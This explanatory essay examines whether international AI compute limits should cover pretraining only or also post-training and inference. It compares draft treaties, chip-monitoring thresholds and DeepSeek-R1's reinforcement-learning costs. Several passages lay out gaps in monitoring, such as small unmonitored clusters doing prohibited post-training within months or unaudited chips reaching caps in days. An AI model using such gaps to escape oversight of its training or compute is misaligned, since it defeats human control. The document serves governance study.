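# Should international AI compute limits cover post-training and inference, or only pretraining?

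## What would an international compute limit count?

An international compute limit is an agreement among states that caps the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use for artificial intelligence. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, mostly out of concern that AI companies will build systems that people cannot control. A developer uses compute to train a model from scratch, to train it further, to run it for customers, and to run many experiments that are never released to the public. A limit must specify which of these uses it counts, and a narrow choice can leave most of a developer's chips outside the rule.

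Analysts measure the amount of compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). They usually compare speeds to Nvidia's H100 chip, which peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and express other hardware in "H100-equivalents".

### Why limit compute and not capability

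The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until someone can develop it safely. The drafters worry about what an AI system can do, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a threshold on capability would be ideal. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, and by then a dangerous model would already exist. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, because the plan for a run fixes how many chips it will use and for how long.

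*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two further advantages of measuring training compute. A third party such as a cloud provider can potentially check the figure without seeing trade secrets. And because compute costs money, a threshold applies to the richest developers and not to small ones.

Chips are also physical objects from a short supply chain, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost. A handful of companies design the advanced chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print their finest features. The chips are then concentrated in data centres that are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million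 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from a few cloud companies, so a government seeking records would have few firms to ask. Smaller clusters are harder to monitor, and MIRI's staff acknowledge that authorities probably could not reliably monitor one of 16 H100s.

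Compute is only a rough measure of capability. With algorithms and data held fixed, more pretraining compute lowers a model's prediction error along a curve that researchers have measured well. But algorithms and data change, and MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. It believes the recent rate is faster. At threefold, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would after two years allow models as capable as those that needed nine times as much compute when the cap was set, which is one reason MIRI also wants to restrict AI research. MIRI lists as another weakness of its measure that little is known about the gains from compute spent after pretraining. Erben and colleagues argue that the link between pretraining compute and capability has already weakened, as developers rely more on post-training and on longer reasoning during inference.

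According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning. It calls the figure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train such models. Another commenter replied that the strongest models could be among those that used more. The concern is also premature, because 10²⁶ FLOP would still keep 10,000 H100s busy for nearly four months at peak speed.

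### One model, from first run to daily use

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Pretraining, the first stage, is usually the largest single training run. The model predicts the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

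Post-training is all training after pretraining that changes the weights. In fine-tuning, the developer repeats much the same procedure on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, and a checker scores the attempt, perhaps by running the code against tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted model. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout.

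Inference means running a trained model without changing its weights. External inference serves customers, while internal inference serves the developer's own work, such as writing code, producing data for the model's successor or watching other models for misbehaviour. In both settings, the developer can use extra inference on one task by letting the model reason for longer or by running many attempts in parallel. Researchers call this test-time compute.

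In practice, models go through these stages more than once. Erben and colleagues observe that OpenAI updates its models so often that it has become difficult to tell a new model from a modified old one.

### Where reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to word a compute limit that covers training but not inference. Training changes a model's weights, and inference does not. During reinforcement learning, the model generates rollouts (attempts at a task) with its weights fixed, so this step is inference, but the rollouts are produced only to update the weights.

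Rollouts can take most of the operations in reinforcement learning. As a rule of thumb, learning from a word takes about three times as many operations as generating it, because training also requires working backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the result. A developer who trains on every attempt therefore spends about a quarter of the operations on rollouts. If the developer generates ten attempts for each one used in training, rollouts take more than three quarters. Their share of chip time is larger still, because generating text leaves more of a chip's capacity idle. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed and that reinforcement learning achieves well under that, because it relies so heavily on inference.

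*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training because they have different policy consequences. Rapid growth in inference at deployment could undermine rules based on training compute, since more of a system's performance would come from compute those rules don't cover. Rapid growth in inference during training has less predictable effects. It might simply revive the scaling of pretraining, or it might lead to a kind of recursive self-improvement, in which a model's slow, compute-intensive answers are used to train a faster successor that then produces better answers.

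Inference can be part of training. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, a method that Erben and colleagues describe as heavily dependent on inference-style computation and now emerging in language models. Inference also contributes to training when one model writes text on which a developer trains another. Customers' conversations can end up in training sets too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives sample accounts, with invented figures, to show how a company might disclose its compute use. In these accounts, 2 percent of the compute that serves customers yields training material. Negotiators would need a rule for these cases, and Erben and colleagues suggest counting whatever contributes directly to changes in the weights, with stated exceptions.

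### A total or a speed

A compute limit can cap either the total FLOP used in one training run or the FLOP/s of a system or cluster, regardless of what it is used for.

Sixteen H100s have a combined peak speed of 16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, would take about 63 million seconds, or two years. Nobody achieves full use of every chip, though. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the H800, a sister chip with the same peak speed and slower connections, and at those rates the run would take roughly six to thirteen years. A thousand H100s at peak speed would finish it in twelve days, and OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 would need under ten minutes.

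A cap on total operations limits each run but not the number of chips a developer has, so a developer with a million chips can do many runs just below the cap. Epoch AI estimates that a fleet of that size could carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at once. Such a cap also requires someone to decide where a run begins and ends, and whether rollouts count toward it. A cap on computing speed avoids those questions. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, and an inspector can work out this maximum by counting the chips, without asking what they compute. But a speed cap applies to a hospital's chatbot as much as to a training run, and a developer can still accumulate a large total over several years.

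Total FLOP is the more familiar form because regulators already use it. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, but may proceed with the training run, which MIRI's ceiling would forbid.

### How developers divide their compute

Companies rarely publish how they split their compute, so the best figures come from share-offering documents and press reports of spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives the newest figures, from the first half of 2026. Epoch AI has assembled earlier ones.

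| Developer and period | Research and development | Serving customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | Denain and Wu; Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | Downing |

The share that goes to serving customers seems to have risen at OpenAI, from about a quarter of spending in 2024 to half of compute in 2025, and fallen at Anthropic, from about 40 percent to under a third. The estimates use different methods, so the size of either shift is uncertain. In every row, research and development takes at least about half.

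Most of that research compute goes to something other than training the models the public sees. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million of its $5 billion in research compute in 2024 on the final training runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. At two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026, final runs took about 12 percent of research compute spending (Z.ai) and 23 percent (MiniMax). Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The figures also don't separate pretraining from post-training, since Denain and Wu count both in the final run.

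Final runs accounted for roughly 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and pretraining for less than that. Final runs matter more than this share suggests, because much of the experimenting is done to make them succeed. But if a limit counts only final runs, the compute it counts can fall while a developer's total rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, while total development compute probably rose, as projected research spending went from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

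AI systems now do part of the work that the research budget covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in one week of July, AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent of Anthropic's AI research compute, and safety work about 6 percent. The figures come from a snapshot of the company's operations that it published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Any such breakdown dates quickly because compute spending is growing fast. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its compute bill for the whole first half.

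### The state of play

No international limit on AI compute is in force as of early December 2026. The closest thing to a call for one from inside the industry is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures from employees of leading AI companies within a week. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. They did not specify a threshold or a kind of compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposing that the United States start domestically and widen the arrangement later. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he plans to seek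 a compact on such principles during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

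## What do the published drafts limit?

No international limit on AI compute is in force, so draft wording exists only in proposals by researchers and campaigners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for writing or enforcing an agreement. Four contain compute thresholds, while the others focus on verification and don't set numbers. The most complete text is MIRI's, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The comparison doesn't cover a treaty proposed in 2023 or Plan A, a July 2026 scheme that begins by stopping all new training. The thresholds above which the drafts would ban training vary a thousandfold. The drafts also differ, less obviously, on which computations count toward the threshold.

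### Four possible scopes

A limit's scope is the set of computations that count toward it. Four scopes cover the proposals so far:

- A pretraining-only limit counts the first large training run and nothing after it.
- An all-training limit counts every computation that changes a model's weights, so it includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A training-and-inference limit adds a ceiling on the compute that runs finished models.
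- A research-compute limit counts whatever a developer spends on AI research, including experiments, abandoned models and the inference that research agents use. It leaves out service to customers.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and plans to spend another 3 × 10²³ on reinforcement learning. A pretraining-only limit would allow all of this, but an all-training limit would require the developer to stop a third of the way through the reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer had also spent 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on small experiments to find a good recipe, with no single experiment above 10²². An all-training limit would allow every experiment because it applies to each one separately, and only a research-compute limit would count their total.

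The same number can't sensibly limit both training and inference. If the developer serves customers from 10,000 H100s for a year, those chips can perform up to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about three hundred times the cap, without changing any weights. A limit on inference therefore needs its own figure, and the natural unit is FLOP/s or the number of chips.

### A 2023 treaty that also bans possession and use

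Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed two thresholds in an early full treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, states would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems. Above the Danger Threshold, initially 10²¹ FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safeguards such as third-party audits. A single H100 at peak speed performs 10²¹ operations in about twelve days, so the lower threshold would cover many university groups. States would also have to ban human-level AI, regardless of the compute used.

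Both thresholds refer to the compute "required to develop" a system. Miotti does not define training and gives no separate figure for post-training. On an ordinary reading, developing a system includes everything up to its release, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would count. But an inspector could argue that the phrase also covers the failed runs and experiments behind the final model, and a developer could argue that the system "required" less compute than was used because a more efficient method would have sufficed.

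Miotti bans running any system above the cap but does not limit how much inference systems below it may perform, or on how many chips. The ban would have harsh consequences for existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using the many whose weights are public.

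The treaty does respond indirectly to improvements that need no training. A yearly conference would review the thresholds, because dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Miotti lists "the discovery of new prompting techniques" as one reason. If better prompting made smaller models dangerous, the parties would lower the training cap. Because the ban also covers possession and use, each reduction would outlaw models that people already rely on, and governments would probably be slow to agree to that.

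### The thresholds side by side

Koopmanschap and Barten collected figures from three other drafts, all from 2025: *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and several co-authors; Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*; and a white paper by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues that proposes a "pause button" for AI. The table also includes Miotti's 2023 treaty and MIRI's agreement. "Regulated" means that the activity needs a licence in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal, safeguards in Miotti's treaty, and monitoring in MIRI's agreement.

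| Draft | Training banned above | Post-training banned above | Training regulated above | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | no separate figure | 10²¹ FLOP | none |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | no figure; licence for changes that increase capability | 10²⁵ FLOP | banned above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, regulated above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | no separate figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | banned above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, regulated above 10¹⁸ |
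| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | no separate figure | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, post-training included | monitored above 16 H100-equivalents |

The MIRI row differs from Koopmanschap and Barten's appendix only on post-training. They list no regulated threshold for it in MIRI's agreement, but Scher and colleagues define a training run to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the duty to report runs above 10²² FLOP also applies to post-training.

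The gap between a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and one of 10²⁷ matters as much as any difference in scope. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company could have trained them under *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's proposal, with a licence for any above 10²⁵. Miotti's limit rose a thousandfold between the 2023 treaty and *A Narrow Path*.

*A Narrow Path* takes an unusual approach to post-training. It would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however much compute they use. This would cover a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect, which a FLOP threshold would miss. However, developers often learn how much a modification helped only after making it, and this difficulty led drafters to count compute in the first place. Depending on what counts as a modification, the rule might also cover scaffolds, the software around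 a model that lets it do more with the same weights.

Aguirre and Al Ramiah's group each set one limit on training compute and no separate limit on post-training, so how much post-training they allow depends on what the training limit covers. If it covers all the compute that goes into a model, post-training counts toward it and the developer may split the allowance in any way. If it covers a single run, post-training starts a new count, so a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per run would permit 10²⁵ of pretraining followed by 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning.

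### What a speed ceiling would apply to

Two of the drafts also limit processing speed. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence from the equivalent of about 100 H100s and impose a ban from about 10,000, and Aguirre's figures are ten times higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list these limits under processing speed but don't specify whether they apply to a model, a cluster or a site.

If the ceilings apply to clusters, they limit how quickly anyone could reach the training cap. A cluster at the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s ceiling in *A Narrow Path* would need 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, to perform 10²⁷ operations. At the licensing tier, the largest cluster that needs no licence would also take about three years to reach 10²⁵. Aguirre's figures give about four months at both tiers. MIRI explains that it chose its limit of 16 H100s so that a prohibited run on unmonitored chips would take impractically long.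 The match between tiers suggests that the other limits had a similar purpose, although round numbers could produce the match by accident.

A ceiling on clusters would barely restrict a large company's total inference. OpenAI could divide its 1.7 million H100-equivalents into 17 clusters under Aguirre's ceiling, or about 170 under that of *A Narrow Path*, and keep serving its customers. A ceiling on sites would be stricter, because separate clusters in one building would count together, but it would miss chips in different buildings that work on one task over a fast link. Scher and colleagues cover such chips by treating chips as one cluster if they share a location, if links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they perform a workload together.

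If the ceiling applies to a model, its effect depends on whether the model's copies count together, because developers serve a popular model by running many copies at once. A ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on all copies combined would confine the model to about 100,000 H100s, or 6 percent of OpenAI's fleet, which would substantially limit inference. The same ceiling on each copy separately would almost never bind, because a single copy needs few chips. So the two drafts might limit both training and inference, or they might impose little more than a training limit with a speed restriction.

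### MIRI's agreement, clause by clause

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", by which they mean its weights. They list pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as self-play and large searches over training settings when these update the weights. This definition covers all training. Since self-play consists mostly of inference, its inclusion suggests that they mean to count rollouts too, though Article IV, which sets the caps, has no explicit rule for them.

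The drafts also specify how to count an operation. Chips can calculate with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and shorter numbers allow more operations per second. Under MIRI's agreement, a developer reports the total in 16-bit equivalents or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower the count. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so its cap of 10²⁴ is roughly twice as high as MIRI's if two 16-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation.

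Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and the caps, the developer must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute to an international technical body before training. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴. The body's head can change a threshold at once if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

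#### Older models

Scher and colleagues count any further training of a model built before the agreement as post-training, however extensive it is. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train could keep running it, and could fine-tune it with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone or up to 10²³ after approval. They say they chose the 10²³ cap with such models in mind, because nobody can recall public weights but governments can still prevent large modifications to them.

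The text of the agreement is broader than that explanation. Article IV bans "any post-training run" above 10²³ FLOP, including runs that follow the pretraining of a new model. A developer could use nearly 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain a new model but only 10²³ on any run after it. However, the definition of pretraining includes reinforcement learning if it comes before the model's adaptation to a particular task or domain. A developer who moved reinforcement learning earlier could argue that the 10²⁴ cap applied to it instead. Article IV also has no rule for adding up successive runs, although the drafters' commentary describes the thresholds as covering the total operations used to train an AI.

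The chip limit also constrains pretraining more than post-training. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside monitored facilities, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed. At that rate, they would reach the post-training cap in about ten weeks and the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in two years. A group with half a million dollars of hardware could therefore make a prohibited modification to a downloaded model within three months, and inspectors would have no routine access to its chips. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, but that would only double the time.

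#### Inference under the agreement

The agreement does not cap inference. Article VII requires states to accept continuous monitoring of large clusters, mainly to confirm that nobody uses them for prohibited training, and existing services such as ChatGPT may continue. Some provisions could still restrict inference. The technical body may slow chips down, or limit the links between them, so that inspectors can tell inference from training. If inspectors can't get sufficient assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. Under Article VI, the United States and China may together cap the world's annual production of AI chips, which would in time limit total inference.

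The drafters give two reasons for not limiting inference. First, they argue that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous, such as research toward superintelligence. Second, they judged that the models of August 2025 did not "obviously seem capable enough" for such use to matter much. This reason has weakened now that AI systems carry out part of Anthropic's research. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would need controls on both training and inference if they waited to act until a model could cause catastrophic harm when run, or could substantially automate AI development.

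#### Research as a separate restriction

Better algorithms would weaken any cap on compute, and Scher and colleagues warn that such improvements can come suddenly. Their example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By one estimate, it cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress at once. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. States would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work.

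This restricts research topics but does not limit how much compute a laboratory may spend on research. Caps on research compute are a more recent idea. Larsen and Dean give an example in which capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute. A summary by Rodriguez and Cox of a podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, gives the example of reserving 80 percent of compute for customers.

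The research rules mostly leave out prompting. Scher and colleagues exclude methods that do not change a trained model's weights, such as prompting, from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Their commentary on Article VIII goes further than the article by including inference algorithms among the advances to prohibit. They also expect the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better, and to revise the thresholds if necessary. Building a better scaffold for an old model would probably be allowed under the article but might be prohibited under the commentary.

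### Plan A stops training first

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario in July and call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, gives the order of events. Countries first declare their computing infrastructure. The world then pauses all new training runs, probably through inference-only verification, which checks that chips run permitted models and train nothing. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, in which leading companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, without having to release the weights. Countries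 would then discuss any work that worried them and might agree to ban it.

During the pause, Plan A limits all training, with a threshold of zero. If the chips may only run permitted models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have to stop along with pretraining, and nobody needs to decide where one run ends and another begins. Inference continues, and a commentary, *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes existing systems as still available for products and safety work. The limit then depends on whether inspectors can confirm that chips are only doing inference. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to prepare, after which the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in audited sites. The remaining 1.5 percent would be 15,000 of every million H100-equivalents. These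 could perform 10²⁴ operations in under a day at peak speed, or in two to five days at the rates developers achieve in practice.

The pause is temporary because its drafters doubt that a permanent one would last. They note that the START treaties on nuclear arms collapsed after thirty years and that a long halt gives covert projects more time. MIRI's drafters want a halt that could last for decades. This disagreement affects the scope of the limits. If training is to resume within a few years, the parties can stop everything and work out finer distinctions during the pause. An agreement meant to last for decades, and to permit some training throughout, needs those distinctions from the start.

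### The case for counting only pretraining

The drafts by Miotti and MIRI both limit more than pretraining. There is a serious case for limiting only pretraining, though, and much of it comes from Miotti's and MIRI's own reasoning.

Pretraining runs are few and large, which makes them comparatively easy to find. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for about eleven months at 35 percent of peak speed. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts, and conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above that level by their cooling equipment. One image classifier they cite found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A post-training run of 10²³ FLOP would take 100 H100s about a month at the same efficiency. That much hardware fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and millions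 of commercial customers each use at least as much electricity. A ban on such runs would depend on finding and monitoring nearly every chip beforehand.

This argument supports high thresholds more than it supports limiting only pretraining. A pretraining run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI cap, needs only 1,000 H100s for a month, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A pretraining-only limit would be fairly easy to police from outside at 10²⁷ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ it would require much the same chip tracking as a broader limit.

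The well-measured curve for pretraining also makes the effect of a cap roughly predictable, at least until algorithms improve. Nobody has a comparably reliable curve for post-training or inference. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses that need further study, and they give less support for their post-training figure than for the others. A negotiator could reasonably prefer one limit with a roughly predictable effect to three that the parties would soon have to revise.

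If a limit on pretraining keeps anyone from creating a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments also don't have to supervise what people do with such a model. Supervising inference would be more invasive, as the MIRI drafters acknowledge, because it means examining how people use AI. They describe their focus on large training runs as a compromise that preserves the safe use of existing models. Governments seem more likely to accept that than limits on services their citizens use every day.

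All of this assumes that pretraining largely determines what a model can do. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues saw early signs that this was changing, citing OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer. They wrote that an innovation making much better use of fine-tuning or inference would pose a major risk to the agreement, possibly with little warning. They thought the agreement would probably be sufficient "if implemented soon", but no government has implemented it.

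## How much capability does post-training add, and for how much compute?

The argument for counting only pretraining fails if a developer can pretrain a modest model and then make it far more capable with further training. Developers have been doing roughly this with reinforcement learning since OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the most detailed account of the method, and its figures show that reinforcement learning used a few percent as much compute as pretraining. Other companies have since used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, or more, and researchers disagree about how much more it can improve models.

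### How reinforcement learning improves a fixed model

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. They gave it mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers software could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. The software gave credit for a correct final answer and for following a set format, but did not grade the reasoning.

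The training method compares the model's attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and each attempt scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, regardless of format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the model improves only on problems it already solves some of the time.

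Guo and colleagues named the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. As training went on, it wrote increasingly long solutions, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had shown it examples of this behaviour, but longer reasoning that caught its own errors earned more reward, so training made it more frequent. This matters for counting compute because part of the gain appears only if the model also writes longer answers, which take more compute, each time someone uses it. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written several analyses of compute scaling, estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the first reasoning models gained more from using about thirty times as much reasoning than from better reasoning at each step.

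DeepSeek trained once on each attempt, so generating the attempts took about a quarter of the operations and updating the weights took the rest. Epoch AI assumes chips run at only 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning.

Rollouts and weight updates can also run in different places. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, assign some chips to rollouts and others to updates, and keep both busy by immediately sending each new version of the weights to the rollout chips. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used separate clusters for its model Composer 2. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it generated rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each update, it sent them only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes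 for a model with about a trillion weights. Cursor also ran hundreds of thousands of small virtual computers in which the model edited and tested code. These run on ordinary processors, which a limit on AI chips wouldn't count.

### What DeepSeek-R1 cost and gained

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. It then made a more readable and versatile version, DeepSeek-R1, by starting again from the same base model and alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. That took another 41,000 chip-hours, plus 5,000 to create fine-tuning examples. Guo and colleagues price the total of 147,000 chip-hours at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. This excludes their preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

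Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75 percent of the chip-hours that DeepSeek had spent on pretraining. The full 147,000 chip-hours come to about 5.5 percent. The share of operations is smaller. Running at 5 to 20 percent of peak speed, H800s would perform between 3 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP in 147,000 chip-hours. Pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 14.8 trillion words and word fragments, 37 billion weights active at a time, and six operations per active weight for each word or fragment. By that estimate, DeepSeek added between 1 and 3 percent to the operations behind the base model.

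During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The low starting score somewhat exaggerates the gain, because a raw pretrained model is poor at answering questions of any kind. A fairer comparison is DeepSeek-V3, the assistant that DeepSeek had already built from the same base model with conventional post-training.

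| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024, mathematics | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1134 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% |
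| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.5% | 90.8% |

Memorised answers probably don't explain much of this gain. DeepSeek removed passages that matched the test questions from its training text, though it acknowledges that paraphrases of older tests may have remained. The Chinese olympiad took place after the base model's July 2024 training cutoff, and R1 gained as much there as on most of the other tests.

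The gains depend heavily on the subject. R1 roughly doubled V3's score in contest mathematics and came close to doing so in programming puzzles, while its general knowledge hardly changed. It improved only modestly at repairing software. This is because checking an attempt at a software task takes a long time, and Guo and colleagues say they had not yet applied reinforcement learning to such tasks on a large scale.

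### From a few percent to several times pretraining

Companies in the United States have disclosed less. OpenAI reported using more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, but it removed the numbers from the compute axes of its best-known chart. Ord writes that many believe even o3's reinforcement learning took much less than the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining.

The analyst firm SemiAnalysis makes the stronger claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, post-training alone produced 18 months of progress in the industry's best-known products. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but it fits Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

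Elon Musk's company xAI was more open about its model Grok 4. It announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. xAI used more than ten times as much compute as it had previously used for reinforcement learning, and reported smooth gains throughout. According to Ord, a chart in the launch video showed pretraining and reinforcement learning using about the same amount of compute. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

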